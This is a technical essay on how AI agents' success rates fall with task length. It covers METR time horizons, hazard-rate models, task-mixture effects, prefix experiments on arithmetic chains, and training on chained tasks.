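Mertens and colleagues compare the slope of −0.27 in their survey with a slope of −1.08 for METR's software tasks. But −1.08 is too shallow for a typical model that METR tested. It would make the 50% horizon 19 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold gap, which implies slopes between −2.3 and −1.8.

The slope of −1.08 most likely comes from pooling many models in one curve. Pooling flattens a curve when the models differ greatly in ability. For example, if two models both had a slope of −2, but one had a 50% horizon of 2 minutes and the other 200 minutes, a single curve fitted to both would be flatter than either model's own curve.

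| Human task duration | Weaker model | Stronger model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 20 minutes | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 2% | 50% | 26% |

The log-odds of the average success rate fall from 1.05 to 0 to −1.05, so the pooled slope is −1.05, about half as steep as either model's slope. The average falls slowly because the weaker model starts to fail at much shorter tasks than the stronger one. The real models METR tested are even further apart. In the original paper, the 50% horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3.

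Pooling the models barely changes the survey's slope, because they are much closer in ability than METR's. For a single model, the slope is about −2 on METR's tasks and about −0.25 in the survey, so the difference is eightfold rather than the fourfold difference suggested by Mertens and colleagues' figures.

This also weakens the case that errors in the raters' duration estimates explain the survey's flat slope. The rough correction based on developers' estimates of their own work would steepen that slope to about −0.6, which is more than half of −1.08 but less than a third of −2. Errors in METR's task times probably flatten its slopes too.

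Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the type of task. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Tasks that take humans longer therefore usually have more steps that depend on one another. The survey reduces a week-long project to an outline of at most 700 words, which may need few such steps.

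Scoring also differs. A program either passes METR's automatic tests or fails them, so success rates can range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The survey's raters judged whether a manager would accept a piece of writing, and disagreement or leniency among them would compress success rates toward the middle. The scoring method also affects measured success, since METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when automatic tests score it.

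METR's slope may also be steep partly because its sets of tasks differ. Its shortest tasks are single steps, such as choosing the right file from a list, while many of the longer ones require an agent to explore an unfamiliar system. Kwa and colleagues noticed a sudden change in success rates at about one minute, where the first kind gives way to the second. The fitted slope includes this change as if it were an effect of duration.

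Time horizons give a misleading comparison of progress on the two kinds of work because the slopes differ so much. Newer models have improved much more on METR's software tasks than on the survey's written work, even though time horizons have grown more slowly on the software tasks. On METR's 228 tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023, compared with every 2.7 months in the survey. But with a slope of −2, METR's doubling time corresponds to a yearly gain of about 1.7 in log-odds, roughly four times the survey's 0.41.

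## Whether curves across tasks show how errors build up within a task

The chain model and the half-life model describe a single task, in which one fatal error ends the attempt. A success-duration curve does not directly show how errors build up within a task, because its short and long ends come from different tasks. Several analysts have nevertheless read METR's curves as if they followed one long task from start to finish. On that reading, the shape of a curve shows whether an AI agent makes errors more or less often as it works, and a rotation or parallel shift shows how this changes between models.

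### From a constant to a falling hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that none has happened so far. Toby Ord's 2025 essay proposing the half-life model assumes that this rate is constant per minute of human work. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise. Ord also drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two, though Ord did not compare the fits formally.

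The constant-hazard model fitted human results less well. People succeeded on about half of METR's tasks at the 1.5-hour mark and still on more than 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, would be about 0.4%. (The essay gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the contrast.)

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data:

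success rate = exp(−(T/λ)^κ)

The scale λ (lambda) stretches the whole curve along the time axis. The shape κ (kappa) controls how the hazard changes as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Every AI model had a shape significantly below 1, and Ord describes the values as clustering around 0.6. For humans the shape was about 0.37. The second half of a task would carry about 52% as much risk as the first half with a shape of 0.6, and about 29% as much with a shape of 0.37.

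This suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that this effect is much stronger in people. It was less certain which curve to use, because METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull as more plausible in advance. The Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon about 20 times shorter than the logistic fit does.

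### A fixed shape and a growing scale

The Weibull fits also suggested that progress had come from lowering the hazard by the same proportion at every point in a task, because the shape parameter hardly changed from older to newer models while the scale parameter grew.

This is the survival version of a parallel shift. If λ doubles, the new success rate at two hours equals the old rate at one hour, and the new rate at 20 hours equals the old rate at ten. Every time horizon doubles, so on a logarithmic time axis the curve slides to the right by a fixed distance without changing shape.

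A parallel shift in Weibull curves is similar to one in logistic curves, but not identical. A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, so sliding it right by a fixed distance is the same as moving it up by a fixed amount. A Weibull curve bends downward on that scale, so sliding it right raises it more where the success rate is lower. If κ is 0.6, doubling λ adds 0.43 to the log-odds where the success rate was 90%, 0.55 where it was 50% and 0.93 where it was 10%. The change is the same at every duration only if we plot ln(−ln p) instead of log-odds.

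Claude Opus 4.5 looked like an exception, because its first published 50% horizon was about 11 times its 80% horizon. In a Weibull curve, this ratio depends only on the shape parameter, κ. It is about 3 when κ is 1, 7 when κ is 0.6 and 21 when κ is 0.37. A ratio of 11 corresponds to a κ of about 0.48, so Ord was quite sure that Opus 4.5 would turn out to have a more human-like shape than other models.

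The fit gave the opposite result. Opus 4.5 had a shape like other AI models' and a scale like humans', which puzzled Ord. He suggested noise, which is a likely explanation. In January 2026, a METR researcher could not say whether the model's true 50% horizon was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, the gap narrowed to about 8-fold, which corresponds to a shape of 0.56 and makes Opus 4.5 look ordinary.

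### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Zhao objects to inferring hazard rates from curve shapes, because a curve across tasks mixes how the hazard changes within a task with how tasks differ. Demographers have known about this problem since the 1970s, and Ord warned in a footnote to his original essay that it could affect METR's data.

Suppose that tasks of every length are an even mixture of easy and hard ones. An agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

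| Human task duration | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the final hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |

The last column treats the average as a single survival curve and calculates the share of remaining attempts that fail in the final hour. This risk falls from 29% to 9%, even though the true hourly risk stays at 8% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. It appears to fall because easy tasks make up a growing share of the agent's successes, from 65% at one hour to 99% at eight hours. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour averages has a shape parameter of 0.67, close to the 0.6 that seemed to show agents becoming less likely to fail as they work.

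METR's tasks probably differ at least this much. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss noted that a sizeable share of the tasks were as hard for AI models as typical tasks that take humans 22 times as long. Errors in the human times may account for part of that spread.

Changes in the mixture can also rotate a curve. Suppose a successor becomes as good at the hard tasks as it was at the easy ones. The log-odds of the average success rate rise by 1.5 at one hour but only by 1.1 at eight hours, an outward rotation. If instead the half-life on easy tasks grows from 8 to 64 hours and the half-life on hard tasks doesn't change, the log-odds rise by 0.2 at one hour and 0.9 at eight hours, a flattening rotation. In both cases the hazard within every task is constant before and after the change.

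### The hazards that a fitted slope allows

Zhao works out how much a curve across tasks can still show about how errors build up within a task. In Zhao's model, each task's difficulty multiplies a hazard pattern common to all tasks, and difficulty has the same distribution at every task length. The common pattern has a Weibull shape k, which describes a single task, while κ describes the curve across tasks.

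Mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the curve across tasks flatter than the pattern within each task, but never steeper. So if the curve across tasks is a Weibull with shape κ, the shape within tasks, k, can be κ or any higher value, but not a lower one. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore rules out a hazard that falls very steeply within tasks, but the hazard could still fall gently, stay constant or rise.

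The same rule holds for logistic curves, with the steepness per natural-log unit of duration in place of κ. The threshold is a steepness of 1, which equals a slope of −2.3 per tenfold increase in duration. At that steepness, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. If it is less than four times the 80% horizon, only a rising hazard fits.

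Most of METR's results are on the uninformative side of this line. METR's average steepness for its original tasks, roughly 0.6 per doubling, is about 0.87 per natural-log unit. In Zhao's fits, the steepness is above 1 for 15 of 32 models on the original tasks but for only one of 20 on the enlarged set. The MIT survey's curves are shallow enough to be consistent with any k above 0.10 for small models and any k above 0.14 for large ones, so the rotation between them is almost no evidence of how errors accumulate.

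### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once helps to separate the two effects. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, it might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. Two independent runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second.

In Zhao's model this agreement between runs reveals k. For two independent runs of a task both to succeed, the agent has to get through its accumulated hazard twice. That is as difficult as a single run with double the hazard, and the accumulated hazard doubles when a task is 2^(1/k) times as long. So

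chance that two runs both succeed at duration T = single-run success rate at duration 2^(1/k) · T

With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. In the invented mixture, two runs both succeed on 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 25% of the hard ones. The average is 55%, the same as the success rate for single runs of two-hour tasks. If all one-hour tasks were equally difficult and the hazard really fell, two runs would both succeed only 50% of the time.

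Zhao applied the method to METR's data, in which repeated runs agree much more often than independent attempts at equally hard tasks would. None of the intervals that Zhao counts as formal evidence clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the original data, estimates of k ranged from about 2 to 4, and all five intervals excluded a constant hazard. On the enlarged set of tasks, nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result in the main analysis. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten did.

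These estimates assume that runs of the same task are independent, that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, and that the curve across tasks is logistic. If runs launched together share a fault, their outcomes will match too often and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao partly addressed this by comparing runs from different batches.

To interpret k as a pattern within tasks, we also have to assume that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it is harder to check. METR's data record only whether an agent completed each task, and each task has only one length. As long as success falls with length, we can almost always draw a single survival curve through the results, whether or not the early steps of long tasks are harder, so more runs of the same kind would not help test the assumption.

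### The same steps in a shorter and a longer task

To test the prefix assumption, Zhao needed tasks of two lengths with identical opening steps. The four experiments used a chain of small calculations. The model gets a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. For example, starting from 2, entries of 3 and 1 give 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same numbers.

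The prompt came from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They attribute failures on repetitive tasks like this to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. These errors add up, and once they cross a threshold, the model outputs a wrong value. Raju and Netrapalli offer this as an alternative to the view that such failures are a collapse of reasoning.

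Each experiment had 100 new chains, and the model attempted each chain eight times at each length. Zhao fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment before collecting its results, but did not deposit the plans with an outside registry. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The second Qwen experiment tried two sampling settings. The table shows how much less often the model got all the shared steps right when they were part of the longer task.

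| Experiment | Model | Lengths in steps | Loss on the common steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7–20.1) |
| Replication, more random sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8–18.4) |
| Replication, recommended sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3–17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1–14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0–36.7) |

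In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The prefix assumption failed on this task in every experiment.

With the recommended settings, almost all of Qwen3-8B's extra errors on the longer task came late in the 24 steps that both tasks shared. Task length made no difference over the first six steps. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate among runs that were still correct was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The extra errors of gpt-oss-20b were less concentrated at the end of the shared steps.

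#### Longer lists or more work?

Longer tasks here have longer lists in the prompt and also require the model to produce more values. Zhao separated these two differences by adding versions that told the model to output only the first values, so the lists could grow without the task requiring more steps.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists, same number of values requested | 11.5 | 16.9 |
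| More values requested, and the added sentence removed | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total loss in percentage points | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt but account for more than the whole loss, since the added sentence seems to have helped slightly. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists account for about half the loss, and asking for more values also had a clear effect. Some of that effect may come from the 69 of its 800 long runs that gave no readable answer. But even if all 69 had been correct on the common steps, the total loss would still have been at least 22.8 points.

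It is less clear why longer lists hurt. The right entry may be harder to find in a longer list, or the model may have had more chances to go wrong because it reasoned for longer. Qwen3-8B wrote 1.42 times as many tokens with the longer lists. Many of its first errors look as if it had used a neighbouring entry, but this was true at both list lengths.

Zhao also tested whether the effect depends on linking the steps. In another version, the prompt gave the correct previous value at every step, which made the calculations independent. Doubling the number of calculations still reduced accuracy on the first 24 by 3.6 percentage points. The loss was larger for linked steps in percentage points but smaller in log-odds, because the model had solved 99.9% of the shorter independent sets. Zhao calls the comparison inconclusive, and it does not firmly support the idea that linking is what makes steps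 harder in long tasks.

#### Rising risk within one run

The experiments also show how errors accumulate within runs of a single length. If the hazard is constant, a 48-step chain whose first 24 steps are all correct 80% of the time should be entirely correct 64% of the time (80% squared). In the pilot, complete success was on average 50 percentage points below what this rule predicts. For gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall was 13 points over 96 steps. The risk of error therefore rose in the second half of at least some chains, whereas the Weibull fits to METR's data had suggested that it falls as a run continues.

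Estimates from whole-task results overstated how much the hazard rises during a task. In one comparison with Qwen3-8B, estimating k from tasks of different lengths gave 7.5, while applying the same method to the steps within 48-step runs gave 4.2. Whole-task results alone cannot show whether the hazard rises during a task or steps are harder throughout a longer task. But when Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell back to the level of a short task.

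The two models tested were fairly small, and they did one artificial task without tools or files. We don't yet know whether the same thing happens when an agent works in a large codebase.

### Less thinking for each task

Other experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside chains of arithmetic. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated questions in one prompt. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when each was asked alone. Some of those successes could have been luck, so they measured accuracy on single questions again in fresh runs before comparing it with accuracy in groups.

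Accuracy fell on six of the eight question sets. The other two need little reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when ten questions shared a prompt. The smaller open models mostly lost more.

The open models also spent less reasoning on each question as the number of questions grew. In the median case, reasoning per question scaled as n^(−0.54), where n is the number of questions, so with ten questions each would get about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Questions that needed long reasoning lost about the same proportion as those that needed little, but they failed much more often. Li and colleagues conclude that models ration their reasoning badly, but do not know what causes the rationing.

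This cannot fully explain the arithmetic chains. When Zhao doubled the number of linked steps, Qwen3-8B wrote more per step, 195 tokens instead of 144. It wrote less per step only on the independent calculations, 48 tokens instead of 54. Longer tasks can therefore make individual steps harder in more than one way.

Training can reduce the accuracy a model loses when it shortens its reasoning. Li and colleagues examined an open model, OLMo 3 7B, after three successive stages of training. As prompts grew longer, its reasoning shrank at a similar rate at each stage, but after the final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the same reduction lowered its accuracy much less. The model therefore improved on longer prompts even though the questions in them were unrelated. If a curve showed this as a gain on long tasks, readers could easily think the model had learned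 to combine subtasks.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how long a model can carry out a plan it has been given. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The prompt contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the user's messages supplied the plan.

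The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. Larger models completed considerably more turns before making a mistake.

The experiment shows that larger models can stay accurate for more turns on a task that needs no extra knowledge. It doesn't show that the success curve flattens in log-odds, because accuracy on the first turns is already too high to rise much in percentage points. A rise from 99% to 99.9% on a single turn would be hard to see on a graph, yet it adds 2.3 to the log-odds. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the MIT survey, where size helped most on short tasks, although it looks like the reverse.

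Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Adding more mistakes to the record lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model's past errors make new ones more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

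Only part of this can affect a hazard rate, because if one error spoils a task, the attempt has already failed by the time self-conditioning begins. The risk of a first error rises with the length of an otherwise correct record, and greater model size largely removed this effect. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where an agent can still recover, such as debugging a program, because one mistake makes recovery harder. Larger size and reasoning before answering therefore helped with different problems in the same long run, but a curve of completed tasks would show both as higher success on longer tasks.

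### Rotations and parallel shifts without a change in combining skill

If steps become harder inside a longer task, the movement of a curve doesn't directly show how the reliability of each step has changed. In a final invented example, any error makes the task fail. A model makes errors on 1% of steps in a 10-step task, and its error rate rises with the square root of the number of steps, to 2% in a 40-step task and 2.8% in an 80-step task. One successor has a 1% error rate at every length. Another halves the original model's error rate in 10-step tasks, but its error rate grows faster with length, so it has no advantage over the original at 80 steps.

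| Steps in the task | Original model | Length no longer adds errors | Fewer errors in short tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 40 | 45% | 67% | 53% |
| 80 | 10% | 45% | 10% |

The first successor's log-odds rise by 0, 0.9 and 2.0, so its curve rotates and becomes flatter. We would expect this pattern from training in combining subtasks, but better lookup in a long prompt could account for all of it. The second successor's log-odds rise by 0.7, 0.3 and 0, an outward rotation like the one between small and large models in the MIT survey. That model may combine results as well as its predecessor but be more sensitive to long inputs.

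A parallel shift is no easier to interpret, because an equal gain in log-odds at every length can come from smaller per-step improvements in the longer tasks. To raise the original model's log-odds of success by 0.7 at every length, a successor would need a per-step error rate 50% lower than the original's in the 10-step task, 41% lower in the 40-step task and 27% lower in the 80-step task.

How much this matters depends on the tasks. The instructions in the MIT survey are short even for a week's work, so it has no close equivalent of the longer lists that caused most of the drop in performance in Zhao's experiments. A model might still give each part of a large plan less thought, as Li and colleagues found with groups of questions. METR's long tasks are more susceptible, because an agent working for many hours accumulates files, command outputs and its own earlier attempts.

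Zhao proposes a fairly easy way to test this, in which benchmark designers create shorter and longer versions of the same task with identical openings and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. If a newer model improved on the opening equally in both versions, its steps would have become more reliable, whereas if it improved mainly in the longer version, it would have become better at handling longer tasks.

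## Training on longer sequences: where along the curve the gains fall

Zhao's checkpoint test could show that a newer model handles longer tasks better, but not which part of its training made the difference. To find that out, researchers have to vary the length of the training tasks and measure success separately at each test length. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly with small models and artificial tasks.

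Their experiments are the most direct evidence on Mertens and colleagues' suggestion that long tasks need extra training in combining their parts. The suggestion contains three claims:

- Training on long sequences improves success on long tasks.
- It improves long tasks more than short ones, which flattens the success curve.
- An equal amount of training on short tasks would not have helped long tasks as much.

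Testing a model before and after training can show whether it improves on long tasks, but checking whether it improves more on long tasks than on short ones requires measuring the log-odds of success at several task lengths. Testing the claim about short-task training also requires a control, a copy of the same model given the same amount of training on short tasks only.

### Training at one length or several

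In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on planning puzzles. In one, Blocksworld, a gripper moves blocks between stacks. The model reads the starting position and a list of moves already made, then picks a move that can be made next. A puzzle's depth is the number of moves already made, so a deeper puzzle has more changes to track. The training was supervised, so the models learned to reproduce correct answers instead of earning rewards for their own attempts.

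One version of each model was trained on a mixture of depths 2, 4 and 6, and another on depth 6 alone, both for 300 steps. The mixture did better in 18 of the 19 combinations of model and puzzle at depth 2, in 17 at depth 4 and in 16 at depth 6. For each model, the average gain was largest at depth 2.

Both versions trained on the longest sequences, and the mixture added the shorter ones. The result is therefore evidence for keeping short examples in the training data, not evidence that training on longer sequences mainly helps short tasks. Unsurprisingly, the short examples helped most on short tests.

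Long and colleagues also trained separate models, each on a single depth, which comes closer to showing where along the curve the gains fall. The table averages their results over 22 combinations of model and puzzle, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test depth | Trained on depth 2 only | Trained on depth 6 only | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 94.3% | −1.6 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 97.1% | +1.2 |
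| 6 | 84.8% | 97.3% | +1.9 |

Compared with short training, long training flattened the curve so much that success no longer fell with depth. The log-odds are rough because scores near 100% leave few errors to count. But the two curves cross between depths 2 and 4, so the flattening does not depend on the choice of scale. In all 22 combinations, depth-6 training did better than depth-2 training on depth-6 tests and no better on depth-2 tests.

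All three claims hold in this experiment, but the lower scores at depth 2 count against the idea that the models learned to combine steps, because a model that can follow six moves should easily follow two. Long and colleagues conclude that the models specialised in the depth they had practised.

A still smaller model, with half a billion parameters, specialised even more. Its task was to predict the final state of an artificial world after a series of actions. When trained only on 16-action sequences, it scored 0.3 percentage points lower on 16-action tests than when trained on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions, but 59 points lower on single actions.

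### Chains of school mathematics problems

Reinforcement learning on chained problems shows more clearly where the gains fall, because it usually improves short tasks too. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built chains from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet in the next problem, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter in the one after. The model gets a reward only if the final answer is correct.

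Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct went through five training stages of 200 steps each, starting with single problems and ending with chains of five. The control used the same amount of computation to train on single problems only.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | After single problems only | After growing chains | Log-odds gain from single problems | Log-odds gain from growing chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
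| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% | 0 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 0.08 | 1.08 |

Training on single problems rotated the curve outward, with most of the gain on the shortest task, while training on growing chains flattened it. With the number of problems as a proxy for task duration, the slope between one and five problems changed from about −7.0 to −7.3 after single-problem training and to −5.8 after chain training. This is the best evidence for the third claim, because the control used equal computation but barely improved performance on chains.

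The curve rotated outward even though the model's size did not change. A change in what a model is trained on can therefore, alone, rotate the curve in the same direction as in the MIT survey's comparison of model sizes.

The choice of scale can mislead in either direction. In percentage points, the gain from chain training shrinks from 23 on two problems to 6 on five, which would suggest that longer chains benefited less. On *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of calls to software services, the gap between the best and worst of 19 models widens from 20 percentage points on single tasks to 29 on chains of 20, but in log-odds it narrows from 2.1 to 1.2.

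#### One link or many

Almost all of the flattening in the *h1* experiment comes from the difference between the gains at one problem and at two. From two problems to five, the gains are all close to 1, and the differences between them are well within the noise. The published percentages imply about 300 to 480 test chains at each of these lengths, so the standard error of the gain at five problems is roughly 0.35. The gains at one and two problems differ by about four standard errors.

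Training a model to combine steps could therefore produce something close to a parallel shift if even the shortest tasks in a study involve at least one link between steps. Many of the short tasks in the MIT survey, such as the restaurant bills, involve such a link. The same training would produce a flattening rotation in a study that included tasks with no links.

The intermediate results also suggest that the model learned something general about links. After training only on single problems and pairs, it had made more than half of its eventual log-odds gain on chains of three, four and five. By the end of training it also solved 3.5% of six-problem chains and 2.2% of eight-problem chains, up from zero, although it had not trained on either length.

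Some of the gain may come from learning to follow an unusual kind of instruction. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems but only 35% of pairs. If failures on the two problems were independent, it should have solved about 69% of pairs. In a longer example from Motwani and colleagues, the untrained model inserts an earlier answer in the wrong place and skips several events in the story. The trained model rewrites each problem with the right number filled in before solving it.

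#### Two more models

Motwani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, though without an equal-compute control. Llama-3.2-3B improved by 0.16 in log-odds on single problems and by 1.40, 1.51 and 1.67 on chains of two, three and four. The gain again rose sharply from one problem to two and much less after that.

Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on harder competition problems, gained only 0.15, 0.16, 0.38 and 0.26 on chains of one to four problems, probably in part because it had less to learn about chains. Before training, it solved 74% of single problems and 53% of pairs, close to the 55% expected if the problems in a pair were independent. Chain training seems to help most when linking problems makes them much harder to solve.

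### Would more practice on short tasks have been enough?

*R-HORIZON* (2025) made a similar comparison with a stronger starting model, R1-Qwen-7B, which already wrote long reasoning before answering. One copy was trained on single mathematics problems and another on pairs in which the second problem used the answer to the first. The table gives each copy's change in log-odds from the starting model, counting a chain of problems as solved only if every answer was right.

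| Test problems | Singles after single training | Chains after single training | Singles after pair training | Chains after pair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, chains of eight | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| AIME 2024, pairs | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2025, pairs | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| AMC 2023, pairs | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.47 |

On all four test sets, single-problem training rotated the curve outward and pair training flattened it. On the two sets from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, pair training beat single-problem training even on single problems. That result is uncertain because each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

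After training on chains of four problems, the model solved 51% of the eight-problem chains, compared with 21% after training on pairs and 12% before training. Its success rate on single MATH500 problems was still 95%. Going beyond pairs made a large difference here, unlike in the school-problem experiment, perhaps because the test chains were so long.

The control is weaker than in *h1*. A pair of problems takes more reasoning than a single one, so each training step on pairs uses more computation, which could explain some of the advantage of pair training.

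The same objection applies to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave both groups the same number of training steps. The tasks involve data structures, the standard ways programs organise information. A short task might be to insert the number 4 at the second position in a list. A long task is a series of such operations, each applied to the result of the one before. The models were trained on lengths of 5 to 10 and tested on lengths of up to 30.

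For Qwen3-4B, training on single operations helped only slightly on sequences of insertions. It helped little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions, and OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Training on sequences clearly improved performance on long tasks and did about as well as single-operation training on short ones. But each training sequence contained several operations, so the models trained on sequences also practised more operations in total.

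One of their experiments largely avoids this objection. The task was to build a segment tree, where separate branches of a calculation have to be combined at the end. Qwen3-4B was already close to perfect on the individual steps, so extra practice could barely improve them. Its success on complete trees still fell to nearly zero after that practice as the trees grew. Training on complete trees worked much better, though success still dropped sharply with size.

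#### Why practice transfers better in one direction

He and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the asymmetry. Suppose that a model makes an error on a fraction ε of single steps. If its practice covered the situations that arise in a task of T steps in the right proportions, then

chance of failing the long task ≤ T · ε

A 1% error rate per step guarantees only that the model fails at most 30% of 30-step tasks. The guarantee is weaker if some situations in the middle of a long task were rare in training, and it no longer holds if they never occurred.

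In the other direction, if a model has no chance to recover from a wrong first step, it fails every long task that it starts wrong, so its error rate on first steps is no higher than its failure rate on long tasks. A model that completes 90% of long tasks must get at least 90% of first steps right. Both results are limits and do not predict how a particular model will do, but they explain why good performance on long tasks is better evidence of good performance on short tasks than the reverse.

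### When long tasks are too hard to learn from

Training on long sequences does not always help. Motwani and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B only on five-problem chains, with the same total computation. Its success rate on those chains fell from 3.6% to 1.5%, and on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 3.2%.

They attribute this to a lack of successes to learn from. Their training method makes 16 attempts at each problem and reinforces the better ones, so if all 16 fail, there is nothing to reinforce. At a success rate of 3.6%, fewer than half of the five-problem chains would produce a success in 16 attempts. Starting with shorter chains raises the success rate on the next length before training on it begins.

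*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar dependence on what a model has already learned. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but had no effect if that training had covered only the separate skills. So training on long sequences helps long tasks only once the model can sometimes link steps.

Evidence on how to mix lengths is less consistent. In the *h1* experiment, training on an even mixture of chains of one to five problems cut the model's success on pairs from 35% to 13%. In *R-HORIZON*, a mixture of one to four problems raised success on eight-problem chains from 12% to 48%, and mixtures also did best in the planning puzzles. The drop in *h1* may therefore come from the small model or that run's settings.

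### Agents that use tools

Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, compared two orders of training on more practical tasks, in which an agent works with several simulated services. For example, the agent uses a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location to choose and book a restaurant. The tasks have three levels, with solutions that average about 5, 9 and 13 steps.

One copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the three levels in order, and another trained on all three mixed together. After 243 hours of processor time, the copy trained in order completed more tasks at every level of a 180-task test than the other copy did after 239 hours. It had also made more attempts in that time, since short tasks take less computation. The runs differed in batch size and other settings, so Yu and colleagues do not attribute the whole advantage to the order.

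Both versions were trained on short and long tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the long ones were necessary. A second experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to answering this. Starting from the same model, they used reinforcement learning to train one version on tasks within a single service and another on tasks that involve several, then tested both on outside benchmarks.

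| Measure | Starting model | Trained on one service | Trained on several services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use of earlier results | 8.3% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Completion of required later steps | 18.3% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| All goals and constraints met | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

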